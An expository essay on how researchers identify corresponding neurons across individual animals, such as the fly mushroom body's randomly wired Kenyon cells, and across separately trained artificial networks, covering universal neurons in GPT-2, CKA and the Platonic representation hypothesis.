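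In zebrafish, the excitatory spinal neurons called V2a cells express the gene *chx10*, so researchers can make the whole class glow and find it in every fish. Konstantinos Ampatzis and colleagues (2014) recorded from pairs of V2a cells and motor neurons in adult fish. They found three subgroups of V2a cells, which connect mainly to the motor neurons for slow, intermediate and fast swimming, respectively. A diagram that treated all V2a cells as interchangeable would show only a moderate chance of connection between a V2a cell and a motor neuron, and would not show how the fish changes speed.

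Direction selectivity in the mammalian retina can also be explained in terms of cell types. Starburst amacrine cells inhibit a direction-selective ganglion cell mainly through branches that point opposite to its preferred direction.

### Random inputs to the mushroom body

These circuits lack individually named cells, but their cell types still have fairly specific partners. The fly's mushroom body, which stores memories of smells, is a harder test. Each of about 50 glomeruli, small clusters of nerve endings, collects signals from one kind of smell receptor. Projection neurons carry these signals to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. The Kenyon cells connect to only 34 output neurons of 21 types, according to *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*.

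In 2013, Caron and colleagues used dye to trace the inputs to 200 Kenyon cells and found that no two cells had the same combination of glomeruli, as Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025) recount in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*. Exact matches would be very rare if the inputs were random. If each Kenyon cell received input from six of 50 glomeruli, chosen at random, there would be about 15.9 million possible combinations. Two flies with 2,000 Kenyon cells each have four million possible pairings of a cell from one fly with a cell from the other, so the expected number of exact matches between them would be only about 0.25.

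Bullock's sets don't work well for Kenyon cells. By his criteria, almost every Kenyon cell is its own kind, because its inputs differ from those of its neighbours, and the next fly has a different collection of kinds. Kenyon cells are interchangeable in the weaker sense that the same rules govern how they get their inputs. The information researchers can pool across flies is about those rules.

The wiring is not completely random. There are so many possible combinations of inputs that finding 200 different ones is only weak evidence against a moderate bias. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,745 Kenyon cells in the hemibrain and compared their inputs with shuffled versions in which each projection neuron kept the same number of connections. Projection neurons that respond to food odours connected to all three main classes of Kenyon cell, while another group, which includes some that respond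 to pheromones, connected mainly to the γ class. When Cheng and colleagues reduced their data to the sample size Caron's group had used, the wiring looked random again.

In a second fly's brain, the pheromone-sensitive group again connected preferentially to γ cells, but the food-related neurons did not spread across the classes in the same way. Cheng and colleagues suspect that missing connections in the second map explain the difference. Kenyon cells that receive visual input also combine shared and random wiring. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* found that these cells sample their inputs at random, but from a largely fixed set. Only 469 of the 7,851 neurons that carry visual signals into the central brain supply them, directly or indirectly.

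### How random wiring can store a memory

Researchers can still explain how the mushroom body works. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) reviews how a fly learns to avoid an odour. When the fly smells the odour and receives an electric shock, some neurons release dopamine across a region of the mushroom body. The dopamine weakens the synapses from Kenyon cells active at the time onto output neurons that make the fly approach. Those output neurons respond less the next time the fly meets the odour, so the fly avoids it.

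This works only if different odours activate different Kenyon cells. Otherwise, a shock paired with one odour would make the fly avoid many others. Projection neurons respond too broadly to keep the odours apart. In one set of experiments, an odour activated an average of 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells. If each odour activates a random 6% of 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 120 cells, two unrelated odours have only about 7 cells in common (0.06 × 120).

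Kenyon cells respond sparsely partly because each needs several active inputs at once. Suppose a cell has six inputs, each with an independent one-half chance of responding to an odour, and fires only if at least five respond. Of the 2⁶ = 64 input patterns, one has all six active and six have exactly five, so the cell would respond to 7 ÷ 64, or 11%, of odours. Random wiring makes different cells respond to different odours without the genome having to specify each cell's combination of inputs.

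The number of inputs per cell matters too. Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues, in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, studied how it affects the dimension of a population's activity, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activity can vary:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If all the variance lies along one direction, the dimension is 1, and if it is spread equally over *n* directions, the dimension is *n*. A higher dimension makes it easier to separate rewarded odours from punished ones by changing only the output synapses. If each Kenyon cell has very few inputs, the cells can't represent many combinations, and if each has too many, their responses become alike. A small number is best, and real Kenyon cells average about five or six.

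Inhibition also keeps the responses sparse. A single large neuron on each side of the brain, called APL, receives input from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them more strongly the more active they are. When researchers removed this inhibition, more Kenyon cells responded to each odour and flies became worse at learning to distinguish similar odours.

Two studies test how much the exact wiring matters. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) built a model of the mushroom body from FlyWire and trained it on 60 odours in sequence. Many physiological properties are unknown, so the researchers tried a wide range of values for them. In 99% of these settings, the real wiring from projection neurons to Kenyon cells made no clear difference to how well the model remembered the odours. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues,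 2020) reports that in living flies, even arbitrary, artificially produced patterns of input can serve as the signal that a fly learns. The circuit evidently doesn't depend on a specific evolved pattern for each odour.

These results concern arbitrary odours. The biases in the wiring may matter for natural ones. Parnas and colleagues cite predictions that the biases make important odours easier to learn and help flies generalise between odours from similar sources. The biases could also make odours harder to distinguish. *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which one fly's structured wiring was worse at this than random wiring.

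### Why averages are not enough

A statistical description of the mushroom body needs more than the average properties of its cells. In *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance*, Abdelrahman, Vasilaki and Lin (2021) compared model mushroom bodies with 2,000 Kenyon cells each. In one version, every cell had six inputs, the same synaptic strength and the same firing threshold. In another, these three properties varied independently over the ranges researchers had measured in real cells. The second version learned much less well. Some of its cells responded to almost everything, and more than half of them never responded when the model had 20 odours to learn.

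The model recovered when the properties varied together in a way that kept average activity similar across cells. Abdelrahman and colleagues then looked for such a pattern in the hemibrain and found that Kenyon cells with more inputs have weaker ones, and that cells with stronger total excitation receive stronger inhibition. A researcher who measured the number of inputs in one group of cells and their strength in another would get both averages right but miss the relationship. Researchers who combine conductances from the ganglia of different crabs face the same problem. But one connectome of a mushroom body contains about 2,000 cells of the same class, so researchers can find the relationship within a single fly.

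### Similar outputs from different Kenyon cells

Even if every fly has different Kenyon cells, the output neurons may not differ as much. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, tested this in locusts. They compared how bLN1, an output neuron that occurs once on each side of the brain, responded to six odours in six locusts. The average correlation between two locusts was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same pattern of responses and 0 no relationship.

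Mittal and colleagues then simulated pairs of flies with the same 50 projection neurons but different random connections to 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each model output neuron received input from half of the Kenyon cells. The average correlation between flies was 0.06 for individual Kenyon cells and 0.98 for output neurons. An odour that strongly activates the projection neurons tends to produce more total activity in the Kenyon cells, whichever ones respond. An output neuron that receives input from 1,000 of them averages out most of the differences. Real neurons are noisier, which probably explains why the correlation in locusts is lower.

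In an earlier model of the mammalian smell system, two individuals' outputs became similar only after both had learned the same odour. Mittal and colleagues traced this result to a step that adjusted each output neuron's synaptic weights to average zero, so that negative weights balanced positive ones and total activity no longer drove the output. Without this step, the outputs were similar even before learning. In their own model, learning made the outputs less alike. This agrees with experiments in which output neurons were more similar across flies with a mutation that impairs learning than across normal flies.

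*The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a single output neuron. In the model, activating 50 Kenyon cells had about the same effect on the output neuron across 1,000 random sets of cells.

Explanations of the mushroom body still rely on some identified neurons. Mittal and colleagues could compare outputs between locusts only because they could find bLN1 in each one, and the fly has a single APL neuron on each side of its brain. Researchers can match the random layer's inputs and outputs between individuals. If the outputs were as variable as the Kenyon cells, it would be much harder to show that two flies use the circuit in the same way.

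### Adjusting to the number of cells

FlyWire has about a third more Kenyon cells than the hemibrain, and most of the extra cells belong to one type, γ-m. Each γ-m cell samples fewer kinds of projection neuron in FlyWire, so the group's share of the input stays about the same. Schlegel and colleagues calculated that the best number of inputs per cell is also lower in a brain with more γ-m cells. The cause of the extra cells may be environmental, since a lack of protein during the larval stage can increase their number.

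Experiments that change the number of cells point to a different rule, in which projection neurons adjust to the number of Kenyon cells. In *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020), Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues killed some of the stem cells that produce Kenyon cells. The remaining Kenyon cells kept their usual number of claws, the endings with which they grip projection neurons, but a projection neuron that normally has about 10 contact sites had only about five. When the researchers increased the number of Kenyon cells, the projection neurons made more sites.

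By this rule, a fly with extra Kenyon cells should have the usual number of inputs per cell, but Schlegel and colleagues did not find this. They suggest that the timing and nature of the change may matter. Missing data could also contribute. Cheng and colleagues found that γ cells in a reconstruction of the same brain as FlyWire had only about half as many claws as those in the hemibrain, and they consider the data for these cells incomplete. Across the connectomes compared in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, the number of Kenyon cells ranged from 1,761 to 2,406, but the average number of inputs per cell only from 5.00 to 6.05. Flies therefore fairly clearly keep the number of inputs within a narrow range, but it is less clear which cells make the adjustment in ordinary development.

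### Can one fly be enough?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether an explanation has to apply to more than one individual. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) supports the view that it doesn't. In his account, researchers explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, which is the organised set of parts and activities that produces it. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes what the part does. In principle, a researcher could run both tests in a single animal. Craver also thinks that generalisations in neuroscience can explain things even though their scope is often limited. On this view, sameness between individuals only determines how many of them an explanation applies to.

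*Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel 2009) describes how biologists extend an explanation from one species to related ones. They assume that the species inherited the same mechanism, look for counterparts of its known parts, and revise the account when those parts behave differently. Bechtel's main example is the daily clock. The discovery of the gene *period* in flies led researchers to related genes in mammals. But the protein cryptochrome, which makes the fly's clock sensitive to light, turned out to be part of the timekeeping mechanism itself in mammals. The assumption that the mechanism was the same helped researchers make discoveries even though it was only partly true.

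The mushroom body is a good test of the claim that one individual is enough. With a complete map and complete recordings of one fly, researchers could explain why it avoids an odour by listing the roughly 120 Kenyon cells that responded during training and the synapses that weakened. The list would be correct for that fly, but it would not apply to any other fly, or even to the other side of the same brain. It also seems to leave out the important fact that a different set of cells would have worked just as well.

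A defender of the single-individual view can reply that this is also a fact about the one fly. If its Kenyon cells had received different random inputs, it could still have learned the odour. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* tested a version of this claim with one fly's connectome. Craver's test also supports citing the group of active cells rather than listing each one, because removing one of 120 would hardly change the fly's behaviour, while silencing them all should. The reply is convincing, so researchers can discover that the exact wiring is unimportant without showing that it differs between flies.

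### Explanations of kinds

The opposing view is that neuroscientists want to explain how flies remember odours, not how one fly remembered one odour, so an explanation must describe what the different cases have in common. Arnon Levy and Bechtel (2013) support part of this view in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*. They argue that what a mechanism does can depend more on how its parts are causally connected than on the details of those parts, and that leaving out the details then gives a better explanation.

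In a feed-forward loop, a pattern common in gene networks, A activates C directly and also activates B, which activates C. If C responds only when both signals arrive, and B takes time to build up, C will ignore a brief signal from A and respond to a long one. This explanation depends only on the pattern and timing, so it applies to any system that shares them, whatever A, B and C are made of.

In the account of the mushroom body, a few input channels spread out to many Kenyon cells, each of which samples a few channels and responds only when several are active. These cells converge on a few outputs through synapses that learning can change. Parnas and colleagues note that the vertebrate cerebellum has the same basic arrangement. Its granule cells typically have four inputs, and *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that a small number of inputs worked best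 in models for every task it considered. Part of the explanation applies to both flies and mice, even though a fly's Kenyon cells can't be matched one to one with a mouse's granule cells.

This supports the view that explanations concern kinds, but here the kind is partly a kind of cell. One Kenyon cell with six inputs can't show whether the inputs are random, because randomness is a property of the process that produced many such cells. The explanation therefore has to refer to Kenyon cells as a group, but one fly has thousands of them, so a single animal can provide good evidence for the wiring rule.

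Researchers need to compare more than one fly to learn which parts of the rule belong to the species. If food-related neurons in one brain connect preferentially to certain Kenyon cells, the cause could be an inherited bias, that fly's development, or an error in the map. To compare brains, researchers need to match the glomeruli and the classes of Kenyon cell, but not the individual cells.

### When two mechanisms count as the same

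If every fly has different wiring, flies might seem to remember odours through many different mechanisms. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the idea that physically different states or mechanisms can do the same job. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that an octopus and a mammal could both be in pain even if their brains were in very different physical states, so pain could not be identical to one kind of brain state. On this view, the same description of what a system does can apply to systems whose parts differ.

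Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) reply that such arguments often describe the psychological state coarsely and the brain state finely. Even two people's brains differ in fine detail, but neuroscientists regularly identify the same brain areas in different individuals and species. Lawrence Shapiro (2000) adds that a difference matters only if it affects how the job gets done. By this standard, it matters whether a corkscrew has levers but not what colour it is.

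By Shapiro's standard, most of the differences between flies' Kenyon cells don't count as multiple realisation, because the connections vary but the steps by which the circuit stores a memory are the same. The sea slugs *Melibe* and *Dendronotus* are a stronger case, because their matching neurons produce similar swimming through different patterns of connection. Circuits with different wiring can therefore produce similar behaviour in the same way or in different ways, and researchers have to work out what the wiring does to tell which.

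Whether two circuits have the same mechanism can also depend on what researchers want to explain. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), Craver argues that whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends partly on human purposes and conventions. Two flies with different random wiring have the same mechanism for learning arbitrary odours, but the biases in their wiring may also have to match if researchers want to explain how they generalise between food odours. But once researchers have chosen the question, they can test which differences matter by shuffling connections in a model or changing them in an animal.

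Some questions about a circuit can be answered only by looking at an individual's wiring. In the simple model above, two unrelated odours share about seven active Kenyon cells on average, but the number would usually range by chance from about 2 to 12. If one fly confuses two odours that another easily tells apart, the reason may be that the odours happen to activate more of the same Kenyon cells in the first fly. The general rule predicts that such differences will occur, but researchers would have to examine each fly to find out which odours it is likely to confuse.

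## Matching neurons and layers between separately trained networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid matching units between networks by all studying the same trained network. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah (2021) counts this among the advantages these researchers have over neuroscientists. Every copy of InceptionV1, an image classifier, has exactly the same units, and Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars. They share thousands of such "footholds", which make the rest of the network much easier to explore. He argues that neuroscientists cannot study a neuron that a colleague has reported, because each brain has different neurons. The colleague also soon loses access to the neuron, since probes have to come out and animals die.

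This is a fair description of work on a rat's cortex, but less so of work on a crab's stomach. A physiologist who reads about the LP neuron can find its counterpart in the next crab, though the counterpart's conductances may be several times higher or lower. A unit in a copied artificial network has the same connections, strengths and responses as the original, so any number of laboratories can combine their results in one diagram without the risk of drawing a circuit that no individual network has.

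Many image networks contain copies of the same unit. In a convolutional network, engineers make units that look at different parts of the image share the same weights. Olah estimates that this often reduces the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Repeated ganglia helped physiologists who studied leeches in much the same way, though corresponding neurons in different ganglia are similar rather than identical.

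But experiments on copies of one network can't show whether a finding holds for other networks. A thousand copies of InceptionV1 are still one individual, like a single crab that never dies or changes. Unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, but if someone trains the same design again from a new random seed, the unit in that position will probably not detect cars, and there may be no single unit that does.

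### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks: features are their basic units, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the third claim universality. They described all three as "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which, that cells form similarly to crystals, was badly wrong.

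Their main example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to a curved edge in a particular orientation. They gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. For example, images generated to make the units fire strongly contained curves. They also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set weights by hand to do the same and got units that behaved much like the originals.

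This is strong evidence about one network. The evidence that curve detectors are universal was that Olah and colleagues had found them in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully. But researchers who search for a feature they already know learn little about how many other features have no counterpart in other networks. The known features may be a biased sample, like the large cells that biologists identified first.

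*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways in which two networks can be analogous: they may produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same specialised job. The last is the closest to two animals having the same cells. If it were common, researchers could hope to compile something like a periodic table of circuits and use it to look up the parts of each new network. If every network has different circuits, studying one network in detail by hand is much less worthwhile.

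### Why a unit's number means nothing

Consider a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output:

*y* = *v*₁*f*(*w*₁*x*) + *v*₂*f*(*w*₂*x*)

Here *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Network B in the table below is network A with its two units swapped, along with all their weights:

| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | Output for *x* = 1 | Output for *x* = −2 |
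|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | −1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Network B | −1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but unit 1 in A computes what unit 2 computes in B. Comparing units with the same number would therefore wrongly suggest that the networks have nothing in common. Averaging their weights gives a network that computes a different function, just as averaging the conductances of neurons from different crabs can give a model neuron that behaves like none of them.

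A layer of *h* units has *h*! equivalent orderings (*h* × (*h* − 1) × … × 1), which is 2 for two units and about 3.6 million for ten. GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, has 98,304 neurons in 24 layers of 4,096, and the number of orderings for each layer, 4,096!, has about 13,000 digits. Training is not biased toward any particular ordering, so two runs from different random starts will almost certainly produce different ones.

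Swapping units only relabels them, whereas a rotation mixes them, so that each new unit is a weighted combination of old ones. Whether this changes the network's output depends on what comes next. If a layer's activations *h* go straight into a set of weights *W*, those weights can undo the rotation *R*:

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

The same is true of any reversible linear change, including one that stretches some directions more than others. But it usually fails when a nonlinear function is applied to each unit separately. Suppose two units receive inputs of 1 and −1. The function *f* turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which *f* leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

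It therefore makes sense to look for matching units only in some parts of a network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the hidden units of each feed-forward layer apply such a nonlinear function, and researchers call these units neurons. The vector that layers pass to one another has no such function. Apart from complications caused by steps that rescale the vector, researchers could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's behaviour. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so only directions or groups of directions could match between runs.

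A layer has a privileged basis if its individual units have special status. Two networks with privileged bases can still distribute their computation differently across units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concluded that networks "do not converge to a unique basis".

### Matching units by their activity

Because a unit's position is no help, researchers match units by how they respond. They run both networks on the same inputs and record the activation of each unit for each input. For a unit *a* in one network and a unit *b* in the other, they then calculate the correlation:

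*ρ* = average of (*a* − *μₐ*)(*b* − *μ_b*) ÷ (*σₐσ_b*)

The *μ*s are the units' average activations and the *σ*s are their standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means the two units' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one unit is always twice as active as the other. For each unit in the first network, the candidate counterpart is the unit in the second network with the highest correlation.

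This method risks the same kind of circularity as identifying cells by their connections. It identifies units by their responses, so the fact that matched units respond alike is not a discovery. The informative results are how good the best match is, whether it beats a suitable baseline, and whether the matched units also agree on some property that was not used to match them.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) began this line of work by training several networks and comparing their neurons. Its methods included pairing neurons one to one, matching each neuron in one network to a few in another, and matching groups to groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), the image classifiers reliably learned edge detectors in their early layers, but units with more meaningful content sometimes differed. The networks also learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided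 them among their neurons differently, so groups of neurons matched better than individual ones.

Later results were mixed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared networks of identical design trained from different starting points and found very low similarity. But Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2021) used a linear map to join the early part of one network to the later part of another, and the combined network performed almost as well as the originals. These findings are compatible if the networks hold similar information but spread it differently over their units.

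### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five language models with the GPT-2 medium design, trained on the same data from different seeds. Changing only the seed is about the smallest possible change between two training runs, so larger changes should generally leave fewer matches.

They recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). For each neuron in the first network, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. The best of 98,304 candidates may look fairly good by chance, so they also found the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, which amount to roughly rotated versions of it. They then calculated the excess correlation:

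excess = average over the four networks of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons (1,253) met this threshold. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, though they did not test enough sizes to tell.

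The other 95% or more may still have something in common. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron with a correlation of 0.8 to a real neuron and 0.4 to a mixture would fail the test, even though it has a close match. Networks may also represent the same features but combine them differently. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Suppose a neuron in one network adds up *n* unrelated features of equal strength, and another network has a separate neuron for each. The correlation between the combined neuron and each separate one is 1 ÷ √*n*, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four, even though both networks represent every feature.

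The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. The most common kind detected a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to medical text or to places in Canada. 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a neuron that fired for the letter and for tokens starting with it. Universal neurons tended to be silent most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one thing. A neuron's best match also tended to lie at a similar depth in the other network. The search covered all layers, so this agreement is evidence that matched neurons have similar roles.

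But many of these neurons had near-duplicates within their own network. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. A neuron with a hundred near-duplicates is more like a member of a cell type than an identified neuron in the biological sense, even if each of the other networks has a good match for it.

The five networks were also remarkably consistent in a way that does not depend on matching neurons. From about halfway through each network, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities suddenly became the more common kind. As with the Kenyon cells of different flies, the population has the same property in each network even though most individual neurons have no close counterpart.

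### When universal neurons appear and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small networks through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose slowly, and it depended heavily on the threshold:

| Excess correlation above | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
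| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons had already appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study doesn't show how early they form. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of networks separately instead of first averaging over four networks.

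They then removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of *P* × log(*P* ÷ *Q*) over all possible next tokens, where *P* is a token's original probability and *Q* its new one. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others reportedly changed them very little.

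The second result is hard to believe. It would mean that a network can lose about 94% of its neurons and perform almost as well as before, even though training could have made use of them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons are active less often than others, which makes the result more surprising. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone concludes that universal neurons account for most of a network's performance. The first result is more plausible, but much of the effect may come from the first layer, where removing the universal neurons did far more damage than in any later layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so damage there would spread whether or not the neurons had counterparts in other networks.

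### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can also compare two layers without matching any units, by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2019.

To calculate the linear version, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and subtract each unit's average activation. For each pair of inputs *i* and *j*, they multiply each unit's activations for the two inputs and add up the products. This gives a similarity *Kᵢⱼ* for the first layer and *Lᵢⱼ* for the second. Then, summing over all pairs of inputs:

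CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* ÷ √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

The result is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The layers can have different numbers of units, because the similarities are between pairs of inputs.

CKA can be high even when individual units do not match, because reordering or rotating the units does not change any *Kᵢⱼ*. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated units, *a* and *b*, with equal variance, and the other has (*a* + *b*) ÷ √2 and (*a* − *b*) ÷ √2. No unit in one layer has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other, but the CKA is exactly 1. Whether the two layers have "the same representation" depends on the question. They carry the same information in the same arrangement, but a researcher who has worked out what unit *a* does in one network will not find that unit in the other.

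CKA can also be low because of a difference that the rest of the network cancels out. For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated units of equal variance that use the function *f* from above. If one unit's incoming weights and constant are tripled and its outgoing weights are divided by three, the network computes exactly the same outputs. Each unit still has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart, but the CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.78.

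Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that such differences can arise in ordinary training. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it through a final set of weights. These weights can undo any reversible linear change in the compressed version. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed to within a strict CKA tolerance at any finite sample size, because each run kept traces of its random starting weights. With weight decay added, which penalises large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had 4,096 examples. Larger image networks only partly followed the paper's theory.

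Another problem is that the chance level of CKA is not zero. If researchers shuffle the inputs of one network so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, the expected score for *m* inputs is:

√(dimension of layer 1 × dimension of layer 2) ÷ (*m* − 1)

Dimension here is the quantity Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used for Kenyon cells, roughly the number of independent ways the activity varies. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.10 if each had dimension 100, and 0.49 if each had dimension 500. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that wide networks can therefore look more alike just because they are wide. Deep networks get a similar advantage when researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score, because more layers give more chances of a high score.

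CKA mostly reflects the few directions in which activity varies most. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared vision networks and language models on images and their captions, and found that three directions carried 80% of the weight in the score. Measured by CKA, agreement between a vision network and a language model was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks. Measured by the full ranking of distances between inputs, it was 51–58%. Two layers can therefore have a high CKA and still differ in most of their finer detail.

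### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues asked whether representations also match across networks with different designs, training data and kinds of input, not just across repeated runs of one design. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network was trained only on images and another only on text.

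Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They gave the images to vision networks and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other. This overlap was higher for more capable language models. By chance, it would be about 1%.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, and corrected for chance. They shuffled the captions many times, found the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded, and treated that score as zero:

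corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Negative results also count as zero. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on which inputs are close to which, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. Gröger's group took the best score over all pairs of layers and then corrected it for chance. But the chance level of CKA is highest for the layers with the highest dimension, which may not be the layers with the best real score. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, the correction can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues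 chose the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested.

Even then, the results depended heavily on how the activations were prepared. In the BLOOMZ family, a different scaling method turned positive trends with model size into negative ones, for both neighbour overlap and CKA. Some families also have only three model sizes, so a trend across them is weak evidence. We can't tell from this evidence whether the overall geometry of vision and language networks converges as they grow.

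### How fine is the agreement?

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. Two networks would then share that neighbour even if they represented the similarities between cars quite differently. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with larger sets. With 1,024 items, a vision network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%, or about one neighbour for every 12 items. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35–62% in the larger sets.

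Agreement between vision and language networks held steady as the set grew only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items rather than the nearest ten. The networks seem to group cars with other cars, but not to place the same car closest. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together and harder to match. This explains the fall, but the fall still counts against the stronger claim that the networks converged on the same representation, because their neighbourhoods would then match at every scale.

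Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend with ability has continued in 55 language models, many of them recent. It partly continued when they measured ability by how well a model predicts text. On tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic, the newer models were more capable but no better aligned with vision. Longer captions didn't close the gap either, since agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words per image.

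You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, asked whether networks agree on distances as well as on neighbours. They gave each shared neighbour a weight that depended on how closely the two networks agreed about its distance:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| ÷ *τ*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances in the two networks, scaled to be comparable, and a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for *τ* = 1, 0.39 for *τ* = 0.1 and almost zero for *τ* = 0.01. The average score across 204 pairs fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings. The weights can only lower the score, so some fall was inevitable. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself.

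You and colleagues also claimed that agreement on relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They connected all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible tree of links and found that the trees of more capable models had more links in common. But such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language trees. The tree test therefore mostly repeats the neighbour test, so it is weak evidence of wider agreement.

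All these comparisons pair networks that differ in almost everything. Networks of the same design trained from different random seeds agree much better. Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia-410M language models that differed only in their seeds. As the set of captioned images used for comparison grew from 256 to 16,384, neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%, while overlap between the Pythia models stayed almost flat. This evidence covers only four pairs of one small model, and a flat overlap can still be well short of complete.

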